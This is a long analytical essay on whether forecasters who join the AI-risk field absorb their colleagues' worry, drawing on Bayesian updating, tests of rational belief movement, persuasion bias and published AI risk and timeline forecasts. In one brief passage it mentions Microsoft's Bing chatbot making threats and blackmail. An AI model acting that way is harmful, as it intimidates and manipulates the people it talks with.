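The tournament and Good Judgment's exercise didn't recruit people for being sceptical, so their results partly answer this objection. But medians are poorly suited to finding people like Lifland. If 16 of the tournament's 80 superforecasters had become alarmed, the median might have barely moved. Forecasters who move into AI are also a small minority, so the share of participants whose estimates rose a lot would be more useful. Among superforecasters and experts combined, the middle 90% of estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

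The 2023 study's narrow definition matters most for Wildeford, because it excluded an AI takeover that left billions of people alive. In July 2023 he put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 1% to 3%. His answer to the study's question would probably have been much closer to the most worried sceptic's 2% than to the worried group's median of 20%.

The researchers also asked a looser question, whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The sceptics' median rose to 1% and the worried group's to 32%. So the two groups disagree about more than whether a few people would survive, but this question, too, leaves out a bloodless takeover. In a comment under the institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, one reader put the probability of extinction at about a fifth of that of extremely bad outcomes in general, and otherwise sided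 with the worried group.

### Have the sceptics become more worried since 2023?

The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out, and the 2023 study began a few weeks after GPT-4's release. In June 2025, Wildeford guessed that the sceptics would now give a higher p(doom). They had reason to reconsider because superforecasters in the tournament had underestimated AI's progress, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later showed.

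Timing can't explain the gap with Lifland, however. He published his 35% in September 2022, while the tournament was still running, so he and the superforecasters had seen the same AI systems. Timing could explain much of the gap with Wildeford, whose estimate rose between 2023 and 2025.

The best later evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. In summer 2025 and in April and May 2026, panelists forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts'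 from 7.86 to 8.06.

The superforecasters therefore moved about twice as far as the experts, without changing jobs. This is what we would expect if they were learning from events, and it suggests that a forecaster didn't need new colleagues to take AI more seriously after 2025. But the question was about AI's impact rather than its danger. In the same 2026 survey, about 70% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the US over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts.

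Superforecasters do expect serious accidents. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that in the next survey, their median estimate was a 70% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The experts' median was 62%. Similarly, Good Judgment's reviewers in 2023 saw a fair chance of expensive failures but very little chance that these would end in permanent defeat.

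Experts' estimates of the chance of a large catastrophe don't seem to have risen as AI has become more capable. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the panel's experts put the chance of one at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament had given 0.35% and 5% for the same threshold of deaths. These were different groups of people, and the tournament's experts probably had closer ties to effective altruism, so the lower figures aren't evidence that anyone became less worried. Nobody seems to have asked the original sceptics the 2023 question again.

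The panel can't show how years of study would change forecasters' estimates either. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that its experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey, which comes to about nine hours a year. Even the sceptics' 80 hours amount to two weeks of full-time work, whereas Lifland's conviction grew over three years.

A fair test would need forecasters who studied AI risk for thousands of hours from outside the field, and few people study a subject that much without taking a job in it. Sempere may come closest to meeting that standard. Even after he grew more doubtful of the arguments, he put the chance of "doom" at 10%, at least ten times the typical superforecaster's estimate in any of the three exercises, though "doom" may be a broader outcome than the ones those superforecasters estimated.

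## What pattern of changes would evidence produce, and do the records show it?

Basic probability theory implies that if evidence alone drove a forecaster's estimates, their rises and falls would balance on average. The published records are consistent with this but contain too little data to test it properly. The only recorded changes in risk estimates are increases by Lifland and Wildeford. The records for timelines are longer, and the two main forecasters at the AI Futures Project have moved their estimates both earlier and later.

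### Today's estimate is an average of tomorrow's

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the next major AI model will be frighteningly capable. If it is, they will put the risk of AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their estimate today should then be

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%

Someone who accepts those numbers but says 10% today is inconsistent, because they already expect their estimate to be higher, on average, once the model comes out.

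The general rule comes from splitting the chance of catastrophe (C) according to whether some piece of evidence (E) appears:

P(C) = P(E) × P(C given E) + P(not E) × P(C given not E)

The two conditional probabilities are the estimates a rational person would adopt after seeing the evidence. Their probability today therefore equals the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is.

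In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith noted that many people became more worried whenever a model like GPT-4 came out. That makes sense for people who hadn't expected AI to improve so fast, but those who had should have worried earlier.

A rational person can still predict which way their estimate will probably move, as long as the less likely change is large enough to balance the likely one. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, will almost certainly move up to 100%. But there is a 1% chance that they will drop to zero, so the average change is zero.

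Carlsmith thought he had broken the rule. His original 5% risk by 2070 came with a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then. Dividing the first by the second gives about 8%, so he was predicting that he would be 92% confident of safety even when machines were better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion. He realized that he would be much more frightened than that. His later fear could be mistaken, just as a person with a flying phobia will overestimate the chance of a crash once on board, and shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. Carlsmith called this a judgment call and chose to trust his future self, who would have more data. The same doubt applies to forecasters who take AI jobs, since daily contact with the technology could correct an error in their estimates or make them too afraid.

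The rule also means that if finding some result would raise an estimate, failing to find it must lower the estimate at least a little. Carlsmith overheard someone say, roughly, that observations could make them more worried about AI but only theory could reassure them. No rational person can hold that position. Carlsmith came close to it himself in the Future of Life Institute's *Joe Carlsmith on How We Change Our Minds About AI Risk* (2023). He said the lack of disasters so far was little comfort, because the theory predicted disaster only above some threshold of ability. That is fair, but he also counted the threats and blackmail from Microsoft's Bing chatbot as a disturbing sign. If so, a chatbot that behaves well should be mildly reassuring.

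### How often should someone go from 5% to 35%?

The rule limits how often large rises can happen. Take someone who starts at 5%, and let *q* be the chance that they ever reach 35%. At the moment they get there, their later estimates must average 35%. In every other future their estimate can't go below zero. So

0.05 ≥ *q* × 0.35

and *q* is at most 0.05 ÷ 0.35, or one in seven. It is exactly one in seven if everyone who doesn't reach 35% falls to zero.

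More generally, Carlsmith says the chance of an estimate ever growing to *x* times its current value is at most 1/*x*. This is demanding for people with very low estimates. The sceptics who ended the 2023 study at 0.12% should have been almost 99% sure that they would never reach 10%. Similarly, someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

People are calibrated if their 5% forecasts come true about 5% of the time. If a large group of calibrated people all start at 5%, at most one in seven should ever reach 35%, averaged over the ways the future could go. Because everyone is watching the same AI systems, one alarming discovery could move the whole group to 35% without anyone being irrational, as long as the chance of such a discovery was at most one in seven beforehand.

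The rises on record are much smaller. Wildeford went from about 15% to the middle of his 20–30% range, and a rational person could have up to a 60% chance of making that move. For Lifland's move from 30% to 35–40%, the limit is about 80%, so neither rise is suspicious. Both limits ignore changes in the end date. Either man may have had a larger rise before he published any numbers, but we can't calculate the bound without a starting figure.

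### If only the people who became worried take the jobs

If 700 forecasters all start at 5% and then see different evidence, 100 of them might correctly raise their estimates to 35% while the other 600 correctly lower theirs to zero. The average would still be 5%.

If only the 100 forecasters whose risk estimates rose sevenfold take jobs in AI risk, a sample of forecasters in those jobs will show a sevenfold increase for every one of them. This would seem to violate the one in seven limit, but only because the sample leaves out the other 600 forecasters.

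Selection doesn't have to be that strict. Suppose that 10% of those who rose take AI jobs, compared with 0.5% of those who fell. That makes ten people from the first group and three from the second, so 77% of the forecasters in AI jobs have become more worried, against 14% of all forecasters. In general, if a share *s* of forecasters rise, and risers and others take AI jobs at rates *a* and *b*, the share of risers among those in the jobs is

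*sa* ÷ (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

Only the ratio of *a* to *b* matters, so a field can hire very few forecasters and still end up with mostly worried ones.

Selection of this kind can't explain rises in risk estimates after the job starts. The rule applies again from the first day, so a new employee's estimate that day should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later. Across many employees, later rises and falls should therefore balance, provided the records include those who leave. If people whose worry fades tend to quit and stop publishing estimates, the estimates of those who remain will again mostly have risen.

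The recorded rise in Lifland's risk estimate came before he took up AI forecasting full time, so it can't be used for this check. Wildeford's recorded rise came while he was in the field, which leaves a sample of one.

### Movement and uncertainty

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), the economists Augenblick and Rabin turned the rule into a test that doesn't require knowing what evidence people saw. People who keep changing their minds should, on average, become more certain. If they move a lot and stay just as unsure, they are probably reacting to noise.

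They measure movement by squaring each change in a person's probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational person, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. The proof takes one line of algebra. If a probability goes from *p* to *p′*, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

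(*p′* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *p′*(1 − *p′*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p′*)

Since *p′* equals *p* on average, the right-hand side averages zero.

Someone who goes from 5% to 35% has moved 0.30² = 0.09. Their uncertainty has risen from 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 to 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275, a reduction of −0.18. A hundred people in the rational group of 700 have exactly this record, even though it looks like a clear failure to change your mind a lot and end up much less sure.

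| Change | Share of the group | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 35% | 1 in 7 | 0.0900 | −0.1800 | 0.2700 |
| 5% to 0% | 6 in 7 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | −0.0450 |
| Average | | 0.0150 | 0.0150 | 0 |

We can therefore conclude almost nothing from one person's path. Augenblick and Rabin give a limit for single paths, but it is very loose. For someone who starts at 5%, total movement must reach 0.95 before an observer can reject rationality with 95% confidence, which is more than ten times the movement in this example.

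### What a panel could show

The test becomes useful with many people and many questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, using data that Tetlock and other researchers had collected. The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% more than their gains in certainty justified. This seems to be a stable trait, because people who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half. Forecasters therefore commonly overreact even on subjects where they have no new colleagues to please.

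The strength of the evidence may matter too. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports, based on an experiment and data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Someone who follows AI for a living regularly sees weak evidence, such as minor model releases and single experiments, so their estimates might swing too far in both directions even without social pressure.

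There is far too little data on estimates of AI risk to rely on Augenblick and Rabin's main test. As a rule of thumb, they recommend a total movement (the sum of squared changes in probability) of at least 3, which would take 34 people each going from 5% to 35%. Lifland's and Wildeford's recorded changes give a total of about 0.016. Careless answers would also distort the result, since random error adds movement.

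The test detects a pull towards 50%. It isn't designed to catch the steady drift in one direction that absorption would produce, but nearly everyone in this debate starts well below 50%, so an upward drift is also a pull towards 50%. For a person who starts at 5%, the formula reduces to 0.9 times the change in their estimate. With a panel of such people, it would be enough to check whether the average change is above zero.

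A bigger problem is that the volunteers forecast 291 events, while AI catastrophe is a single event with a single history. A thousand forecasters could all raise their estimates because the news was bad. To separate that from absorption, researchers would need to record many forecasters' estimates before any of them took AI jobs, compare those who joined with equally worried forecasters who didn't, and keep surveying those who later left the jobs. If the joiners' estimates rose more over the same months, news that both groups had seen couldn't explain the difference. Better access to evidence at work still could, so the researchers would also have to ask what each person had learned.

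### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's timelines

Nobody has built such a panel, but the AI Futures Project has published a long history of its two main forecasters' median forecasts for when AGI will arrive. Kokotajlo's history covers eight years. The last row of the table comes from his April 2026 update.

| Date | Kokotajlo's median | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Inferred later from a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040 |
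| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Inferred later from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Gave 50% to a "point of no return" by then |
| August 2021 | 2029 | His own later recollection |
| December 2022 | 2027 | Median fell around the time he joined OpenAI |
| January 2025 | 2027 | No change |
| February 2025 | 2028 | An argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gap between benchmarks and real work |
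| August 2025 | End of 2029 | Stated after a conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | Overall forecast after the team's new model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Faster progress in AI coding |

His forecast has since moved earlier again. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he gave more than a 50% chance that AI would surpass any human expert before 2029.

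Almost all of Kokotajlo's change came before he worked at OpenAI. His median fell by about 41 years between 2018 and 2021, and by only two more around the time he joined. The timing of the two-year drop is unclear because the history quotes him as saying he joined in early 2022 with a median of 2029, but elsewhere says he joined late that year.

Lifland moved his dates earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, then later twice in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. If each move were equally likely to go either way, the chance of the first five all being earlier would be 1 in 32. That is mildly suspicious, but people who underreact to strong evidence can also produce such a run, because they take the evidence in gradually and keep moving their estimates the same way for years. Lifland's first five moves are therefore consistent with both slow learning and slow absorption.

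The reversals are more informative. In 2025 both men moved their forecast dates later while working on a project famous for early dates. Outsiders could check their reasons, which were a correction to Lifland's model and, for Kokotajlo, slower progress than he had expected. A forecaster who was only drifting towards the most alarming view around them would not have moved later. In 2026 both men moved their dates earlier after AI did better on coding tasks. Together, though, the two records are only slightly stronger evidence than one, because the men share a team, a model and much of their information.

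Erdil, who had criticized *AI 2027*, is a better independent check. In 2025 he expected AI to be able to do all remote work in about 20 years. Patel reports that by November 2026 Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, and that he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. The milestones differ somewhat, but his forecast seems to have moved earlier too.

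### Why medians can mislead

The expectation rule applies to probabilities, such as the chance of AGI by 2036, but not to a median year. Suppose someone gives a 45% chance that AGI arrives in 2030 and a 55% chance that it arrives in 2060, so their median is 2060. A coming test result is equally likely to raise the 45% to 60% or lower it to 30%. The average is still 45%, as the rule requires. But their median will either jump to 2030 or stay at 2060, so they can rationally expect it to move earlier on average.

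Medians also make some changes look bigger than they are. When Kokotajlo first moved his median, from 2070 to 2050, his probability of human-level AI by 2040 rose only from 30% to 40%. In 2021, Lifland gave a little over a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. By mid-2024 his median for AGI was 2035, which implies about a 50% chance by 2036. If we ignore the difference in definitions, a rational forecaster had at most about a one in five chance of making that change. That is a large update, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in between.

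An average date would suit a test better than a median, but it still wouldn't be enough. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of changing averages, however wild, could be likely for some rational person, so an observer also has to know how uncertain the person was at each point. One reader of Kokotajlo's April update asked to see how the full probability distributions had changed over time. Those distributions would allow a proper check.

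Forecast dates also tend to slip later because AGI hasn't arrived. Suppose someone thinks it has a steady 13% chance of arriving each year. Their median is always about five years away, so each year without AGI makes their median date a year later, even if they learn nothing else. Kokotajlo's median was four and a half years away in December 2022 and just under five years away in January 2026. Some newspapers reported his shift from 2027 to the end of 2030 as a retreat, but it is about what the passage of time alone would produce. The shift wasn't steady, though, since his median stayed at 2027 for two years and then moved quickly during 2025.

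A forecaster can become less certain as time passes. A reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project blog said that another year of data should, on average, reduce the team's uncertainty, "or else we're messing something up". But if AGI came to look further away, the remaining probability would spread over more years and the uncertainty could grow. In August 2026 the team moved its dates slightly earlier and said it was somewhat more confident.

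The early entries are the weakest part of the record. Kokotajlo followed AI from about 2013, but the project found no numbers from him before 2018 and guessed each of his first two medians from a single probability. His November 2020 figure was for a point of no return, which could come before AGI, so some of the 20-year drop during 2020 may reflect the change of question. Lifland's 2020 median of 2041 was likewise for "weakly general AI", a lower bar than AGI, and he doesn't know what he would have said about AGI.

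### Earlier AGI and more dangerous AGI

Even a perfect record of timelines would not show whether these forecasters had come to think AGI itself was more dangerous. Carlsmith explains the difference with an example he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. People in a boat think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, they have a 10% chance of dying, so they estimate their risk at 8%. A mile downstream there will be a sign if the river is safe. They will probably find no sign, and their risk estimate will then rise to 10%. This increase is rational even though they expect it, but it is small.

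The same arithmetic limits how much shorter timelines can raise a risk estimate. Suppose someone gives AGI a probability *g* of arriving by some date, and their estimate of the danger if it arrives stays fixed. Becoming certain that AGI will arrive by then multiplies their overall risk estimate by 1/*g*. Someone who goes from 5% to 35%, a sevenfold increase, must therefore have raised their estimate of the danger itself, unless they initially gave AGI a one-in-seven chance or less.

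When Kokotajlo and Erdil debated, Patel listed their disagreement about how well future AIs would treat people separately from their disagreement about when those AIs would arrive. The AI Futures Project's timeline medians don't show whether Lifland's estimate of the risk from AGI has risen, fallen, or stayed the same since 2022.

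## When is a colleague's opinion evidence, and when is it counted twice?

A colleague's opinion is evidence when it reflects something the forecaster doesn't already know, such as an experiment they haven't seen or a flaw they missed in an argument. Forecasters count an opinion twice when it repeats information they already have and they treat it as new. A forecaster who joins an AI-risk organization will hear plenty of both kinds of opinion, and the two can be hard to tell apart.

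Moving towards better-informed colleagues is reasonable, but how far to move depends on how much of what they know comes from the same place.

### Ten colleagues and one report

Suppose a new employee puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, and all ten of her colleagues are worried. Suppose too that each of them would be only half as likely to worry if no catastrophe were coming. Each colleague's worry then doubles her odds. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19, and ten doublings multiply the odds by 1,024:

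(1 ÷ 19) × 1,024 ≈ 54

Odds of 54 to 1 are a probability of about 98%.

This is right only if the ten colleagues reached their views separately. If they are all worried because of one report, and none of them has checked it or added to it, their opinions together count as one piece of evidence. She should then double her odds only once, to 2:19, which is a probability of about 9.5%.

Most offices probably fall somewhere in between. Two separate sources would bring her to 17%, three to 30% and four to 46%. A move from 5% to 35% could therefore be justified, if she found three or four independent reasons for worry, or mistaken, if she heard the same reason from four people and counted it more than once. An outsider who saw only the two numbers couldn't tell which had happened.

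If she had read the report, her 5% would already reflect it, so colleagues who only repeated it shouldn't change her estimate. But agreement from colleagues who had checked it carefully would be some evidence that the report is sound.

Lifland was in roughly this position when his Samotsvety colleagues turned out to be less sceptical of Carlsmith's report than he had expected. He treated this as a reason for a high estimate, although many of their figures were well below his own. That can be rational, because the evidence lies in how much their answers differed from what he expected. If he had expected good forecasters to say 1%, an answer of 5% was evidence of higher risk. But they were all responding to the same report, so their answers shouldn't be counted as ten independent assessments of AI risk.

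### How repetition gives some people extra influence

Persuasion bias is economists' term for the failure to allow for repetition. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) introduced the standard model in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* and showed that the bias makes a person's influence depend on their connections as well as their accuracy.

*An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks* (Brandts, Giritligil and Weber, 2015) illustrates the model with four people estimating an unknown number. Each starts with a rough estimate. In every round, they hear the current estimates of the people they listen to and average these with their own to get a new estimate. They treat everything they hear as new information. After many rounds they all agree, but their starting estimates don't count equally toward the shared estimate.

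| Person | Listens to | Heard by | Weight in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | D | B, C, D | 38% |
| B | A, C | C | 7% |
| C | A, B, D | B, D | 19% |
| D | A, C | A, C | 36% |

C and D each have two listeners, but D has almost twice the influence because one of D's listeners is A, whom everybody hears.

Suppose A initially puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 60%, and B, C and D each put it at 5%. If the four opinions are equally good, the right answer is their plain average, 18.75%. C hears everyone in the first round and moves to this average. In the same round, A moves to 32.5%, and B and D move to 23.3%. In the second round, C averages these estimates with her own and moves up to 24.5%, although nobody has learned anything new, because A's opinion has reached her again through B and D. The group eventually settles at 26%. If B had started at 60% instead of A, it would have settled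 at 9%.

The distortion disappears in some networks. If the four sit in a circle and each listens to both neighbors, every starting opinion gets a weight of a quarter. The group then reaches the right average, though its members might still become too sure of it.

Brandts and colleagues tested the model in a laboratory. Each member of a group of four got a noisy clue to a hidden number, and the members exchanged estimates for sixteen rounds. They earned more for accurate estimates and could see a diagram of the network throughout. In the network shown in the table, they gave too much weight to clues from well-connected members. They kept doing this as they gained experience, and the weights came close to those in the model.

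Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues (2012), in *Influential listeners*, had found that people also gain influence by listening to many others. Brandts and colleagues reran the experiment on one of that team's networks, and the simpler model again fitted. The teams disagree about who gains influence, but in both experiments people failed to correct for repetition.

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found that many people count correlated information twice, though individuals differ substantially in how prone they are to this mistake. Good forecasters may do better than most. The study used laboratory tasks, not conversations about AI, so it shows that the error is common but not how large it is among people like Lifland and Wildeford.

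AI forecasting shows signs of this double counting. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that people treat one another's timelines as independent when nearly everything they know comes from the same ten or so people. In a comment under the post, Evan Gaensbauer recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI was about to pass some threshold. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted were saying so. A couple of them traced the claim back to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. AI passed the threshold about a year later, so Hassabis was right, but Gaensbauer had heard a single opinion repeated many times.

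In *Deference on AI timelines*, Clarke (2023) reported a survey of 91 users of two forums where people discuss AI risk. Respondents most often said they relied on themselves or on the researcher Ajeya Cotra, followed by Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky. In the AI Futures Project's history of his AGI forecasts, Lifland mentioned Karnofsky for 2021 and Cotra for January 2024. Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views depend on similar assumptions, so a person who consults all three has fewer than three independent sources. The survey was open to anyone, and some respondents may have claimed to rely on themselves because it sounds better.

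### Can people keep their own view separate?

The usual remedy is for people to report their independent impressions. MichaelA (2021), in *Independent impressions*, recommended keeping track of these separately from all-things-considered views and saying which one you are giving. He wanted people to feel free to report an impression that experts would reject, partly to stop opinions from cascading through a group. If everyone in the four-person network did this, C would hear the same starting figures every round and have no reason to go above 18.75%.

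The remedy doesn't remove shared sources, because an independent impression can still include other people's arguments. Ten people who have all read Carlsmith's report can give ten independent impressions that rest largely on it. Clarke's advice to ask people how they arrived at a view helps more, since it can reveal that they all read the same source.

It is also hard to follow. In a footnote to *My take on What We Owe the Future*, Lifland wrote that the two kinds of belief are "pretty hard to separate out" on complex topics, when a person weighs many kinds of evidence over a long time. For example, he called his own 35% estimate an independent impression but counted his Samotsvety colleagues' opinions among its inputs.

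Emrik, a commenter under Clarke's 2022 post, described one way this happens. Someone says AI is a certain number of years away and gives technical reasons. The listener finds the reasons convincing but is really using them as an excuse to trust the speaker. Clarke replied that he had done this many times.

Deferring to others doesn't always make a forecast more extreme. A contributor to *Broad timelines*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, stated probabilities close to his own view to avoid starting a cascade. Taking account of other people's views would have widened his range and made his median later, but it would also have raised his probability of very short timelines.

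MichaelA recommended using the all-things-considered view for decisions, including choices about research and careers. Someone who follows that advice might take a job in AI risk because people they trust are worried, even if they are fairly calm based on their own assessment. Joining the field is therefore weaker evidence of a person's own prior concern than it seems.

### Whose opinion should count for more?

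When Lifland published Samotsvety's risk estimates in September 2022, he ranked the forecasts he would defer to.

| Rank | Source | His comments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals with great judgment who have spent a great deal of time forecasting AI risk | Gave Cotra and Carlsmith as examples |
| 2 | Samotsvety's combined forecasts | Admitted he was biased in favor of his own group |
| 3 | Combined forecasts from superforecasters | Fairly confident, from experience, that they belong below Samotsvety |
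| 4 | AI experts with great judgment who haven't spent much time forecasting the risk | Least sure of this one, which could be anywhere from second to fourth |
| 5 | Everything else, including Metaculus and surveys of AI experts | Gave these little weight |

He gave little weight to the expert surveys because he thought most AI researchers had incoherent views about very powerful AI. Forecasting it isn't their job, and many of them don't have great judgment in general.

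The top two sources overlap. Carlsmith is one of the two people Lifland ranked first, and most of Samotsvety had read Carlsmith's report. Someone who moves their estimate towards Carlsmith's and then towards Samotsvety's may be counting parts of the same argument twice.

The estimate depends heavily on which of the second and third sources a person trusts more. Samotsvety gave 25% for misaligned takeover by 2100, and Good Judgment's superforecasters later gave 1% for a similar catastrophe by 2070. If we ignore the different deadlines, a person who averages the log odds and gives Samotsvety three times as much weight gets 12%. Someone with the same evidence about AI who reverses the weights gets 2.4%.

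### Does long study select for worry?

The main objection to Lifland's ranking is that the people who study AI risk longest are mostly those who found the early arguments convincing. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes a version of this objection from the economist Philip Trammell. In his version, people hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim, and those who aren't impressed leave. The rest hear a second round, and more leave. After several rounds, most of the people who know the subject well are believers, whether or not the claim is true.

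A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the case has five steps, and at each step 80% of listeners agree and the others leave. Of 1,000 people, about 410 stay long enough to hear the last step, and 328 of them accept it. So 80% of those who heard the whole case believe it, though only about a third of the 1,000 would have accepted every step if everyone had stayed to the end. Each sceptic also rejected a step that 80% of people accept, so the believers find each sceptic's reason weak. Sempere adds, in an argument about one-sided debate, that those who leave rarely develop their objections.

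Other fields have the same problem. Emrik pointed out that about 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of all philosophers in the same survey. The specialists know the arguments about God best, but many of them probably chose the subject because they already believed.

The reply is that ignoring long study throws away expertise, as it would if we settled a question in string theory by polling people who quit after the first lecture. Lifland thought forecasters should move more towards people with good judgment who had worked on AI risk for years than towards generalists. Raemon, who replied to Noosphere89, had been cautious about AI risk because clever people can argue for false things. Over four years he read the critics and found that many of them didn't seem to understand the main points, so he took their doubts less seriously. He has since found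 some better critics, but they haven't convinced him that the risk is small. Noosphere89 accepted that bad criticism of a claim is some evidence for it, but still thought selection severely limits how much anyone can learn from who wins the argument.

Trammell and Lifland can each explain why superforecasters who studied the risk mostly remained unworried. Trammell would expect this of people who hadn't chosen the subject themselves. Lifland could answer that generalists are worse at judging this kind of argument, which is why he ranked them third.

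Selection makes a worried expert's opinion weaker evidence, though not worthless. In the example of the ten colleagues, each one's worry doubled the odds because they would have been half as likely to worry if there were no danger. Suppose instead that the office hires mostly people who are already alarmed, so that 90% of its staff would be worried if a catastrophe were coming and 80% would be worried if one weren't. Each colleague's worry then multiplies the odds by only 90 ÷ 80, or 1.125. Ten worried colleagues, even if they reached their views separately, would raise a 5% probability to about 15%, rather than 98%.

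In the same office, a calm colleague is much stronger evidence than an alarmed one. Only 10% of the staff would be calm if a catastrophe were coming, compared with 20% if it weren't, so one calm colleague halves the odds of catastrophe. A forecaster in such a job should therefore move only a little towards each alarmed colleague's view, and further towards the view of each colleague who has studied the subject for years and isn't alarmed.

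### Who influenced whom at the AI Futures Project

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, influenced each other's timelines. In mid-2024, Lifland's dates moved earlier, partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines. In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2028, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. Lifland and Jurkovic first estimated when AI would reach the top of existing tests, then added time for closing the gaps between those tests and real work.

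Kokotajlo wasn't sure the argument alone had changed his mind. According to the AI Futures Project, he thought it probably convinced him because events, such as smaller gains from the early, most general stage of training, had already shaped his intuitions. He could have been learning from a colleague or from the news, and he couldn't fully separate the two.

Kokotajlo deferred more openly in August 2026, when the team began using estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. He thought AI made them about twice as fast, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to about twenty times as fast. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. He read staff surveys at Anthropic as suggesting that each doubling took around three and a half months, but he used five months, partly because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt believed it took longer. In the simplest version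 of the calculation, this change puts the Automated Coder about 21 months away instead of 15.

In both cases, Kokotajlo moved towards later dates because of people he respected, which suggests that influence within the group doesn't always make its members more alarmed. Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts are also not independent evidence, because each is partly based on the other's views.

The August forecasts also show that one person can count the same evidence twice. Kokotajlo predicted when the Automated Coder would arrive in three ways, using programmer speed, company revenue and the length of tasks AI can complete. All three gave about the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But he had guessed the inputs to all three himself. The team acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously picked inputs that confirmed their existing views, though they had tried not to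 look at the results first. The agreement between the three methods is still some evidence, but less than if three people had worked separately.

### What the community believes

If forecasters absorb the views around them, there has to be a common view for them to move towards. A February 2026 survey, taken before that year's Summit on Existential Security, an event for leaders in reducing existential risks, gives some idea of it. Attendees estimated the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The question covered all causes, not only AI.

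The answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The middle half was between 14% and 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more. Some of the spread arose because attendees disagreed about whether a future run by AIs with humanlike values would count as disempowerment.

They agreed more about timing. Their median date for AGI, defined as AI able to do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, was 2033, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036. People who gave earlier dates tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so differences in timelines accounted for only about 6% of the variation in those estimates.

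One critic complained of an echo chamber because the organizers had partly invited people who already shared a set of ideas and had given them memos by prominent members to read. An organizer agreed that the guest list was selective but thought the memos had less influence than the critic supposed, because many attendees had probably answered before reading them. Another commenter named groups that might be missing, including academic machine learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. The median is therefore the view of one influential part of the AI-risk community.

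Wildeford's 20–30% is centered on that median, and Lifland's 35–40% is above it but within the middle half of estimates. This is consistent with both having absorbed their colleagues' views, but the middle half is so wide that someone who worked out their estimate alone could easily fall within it too.

The wide range also counts against the simple model of persuasion bias, in which people who keep talking end up in complete agreement. Members of this community have discussed AI risk for years and still disagree widely, so they evidently don't just average what they hear. They seem to share a minimum, since nobody in the survey gave less than 5%. The typical superforecaster in the earlier exercises gave about 1% or less, though for narrower outcomes. Contact with the community might raise newcomers' estimates above that minimum without moving them towards any particular number. But someone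 who put the risk at 1% would be unlikely to attend such a summit, so selection could produce the same minimum.

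## Have these forecasters predicted AI progress well since they moved?

These forecasters have predicted AI progress fairly well since they moved. Wildeford came 14th among about 420 people who forecast AI progress for 2025. Lifland and his colleagues described 2025 quite accurately in *AI 2027*, though progress was slower than they predicted. Neither Wildeford nor Lifland has public scores on AI questions from both before and after he changed jobs, so the record can't show whether the move improved their forecasting.

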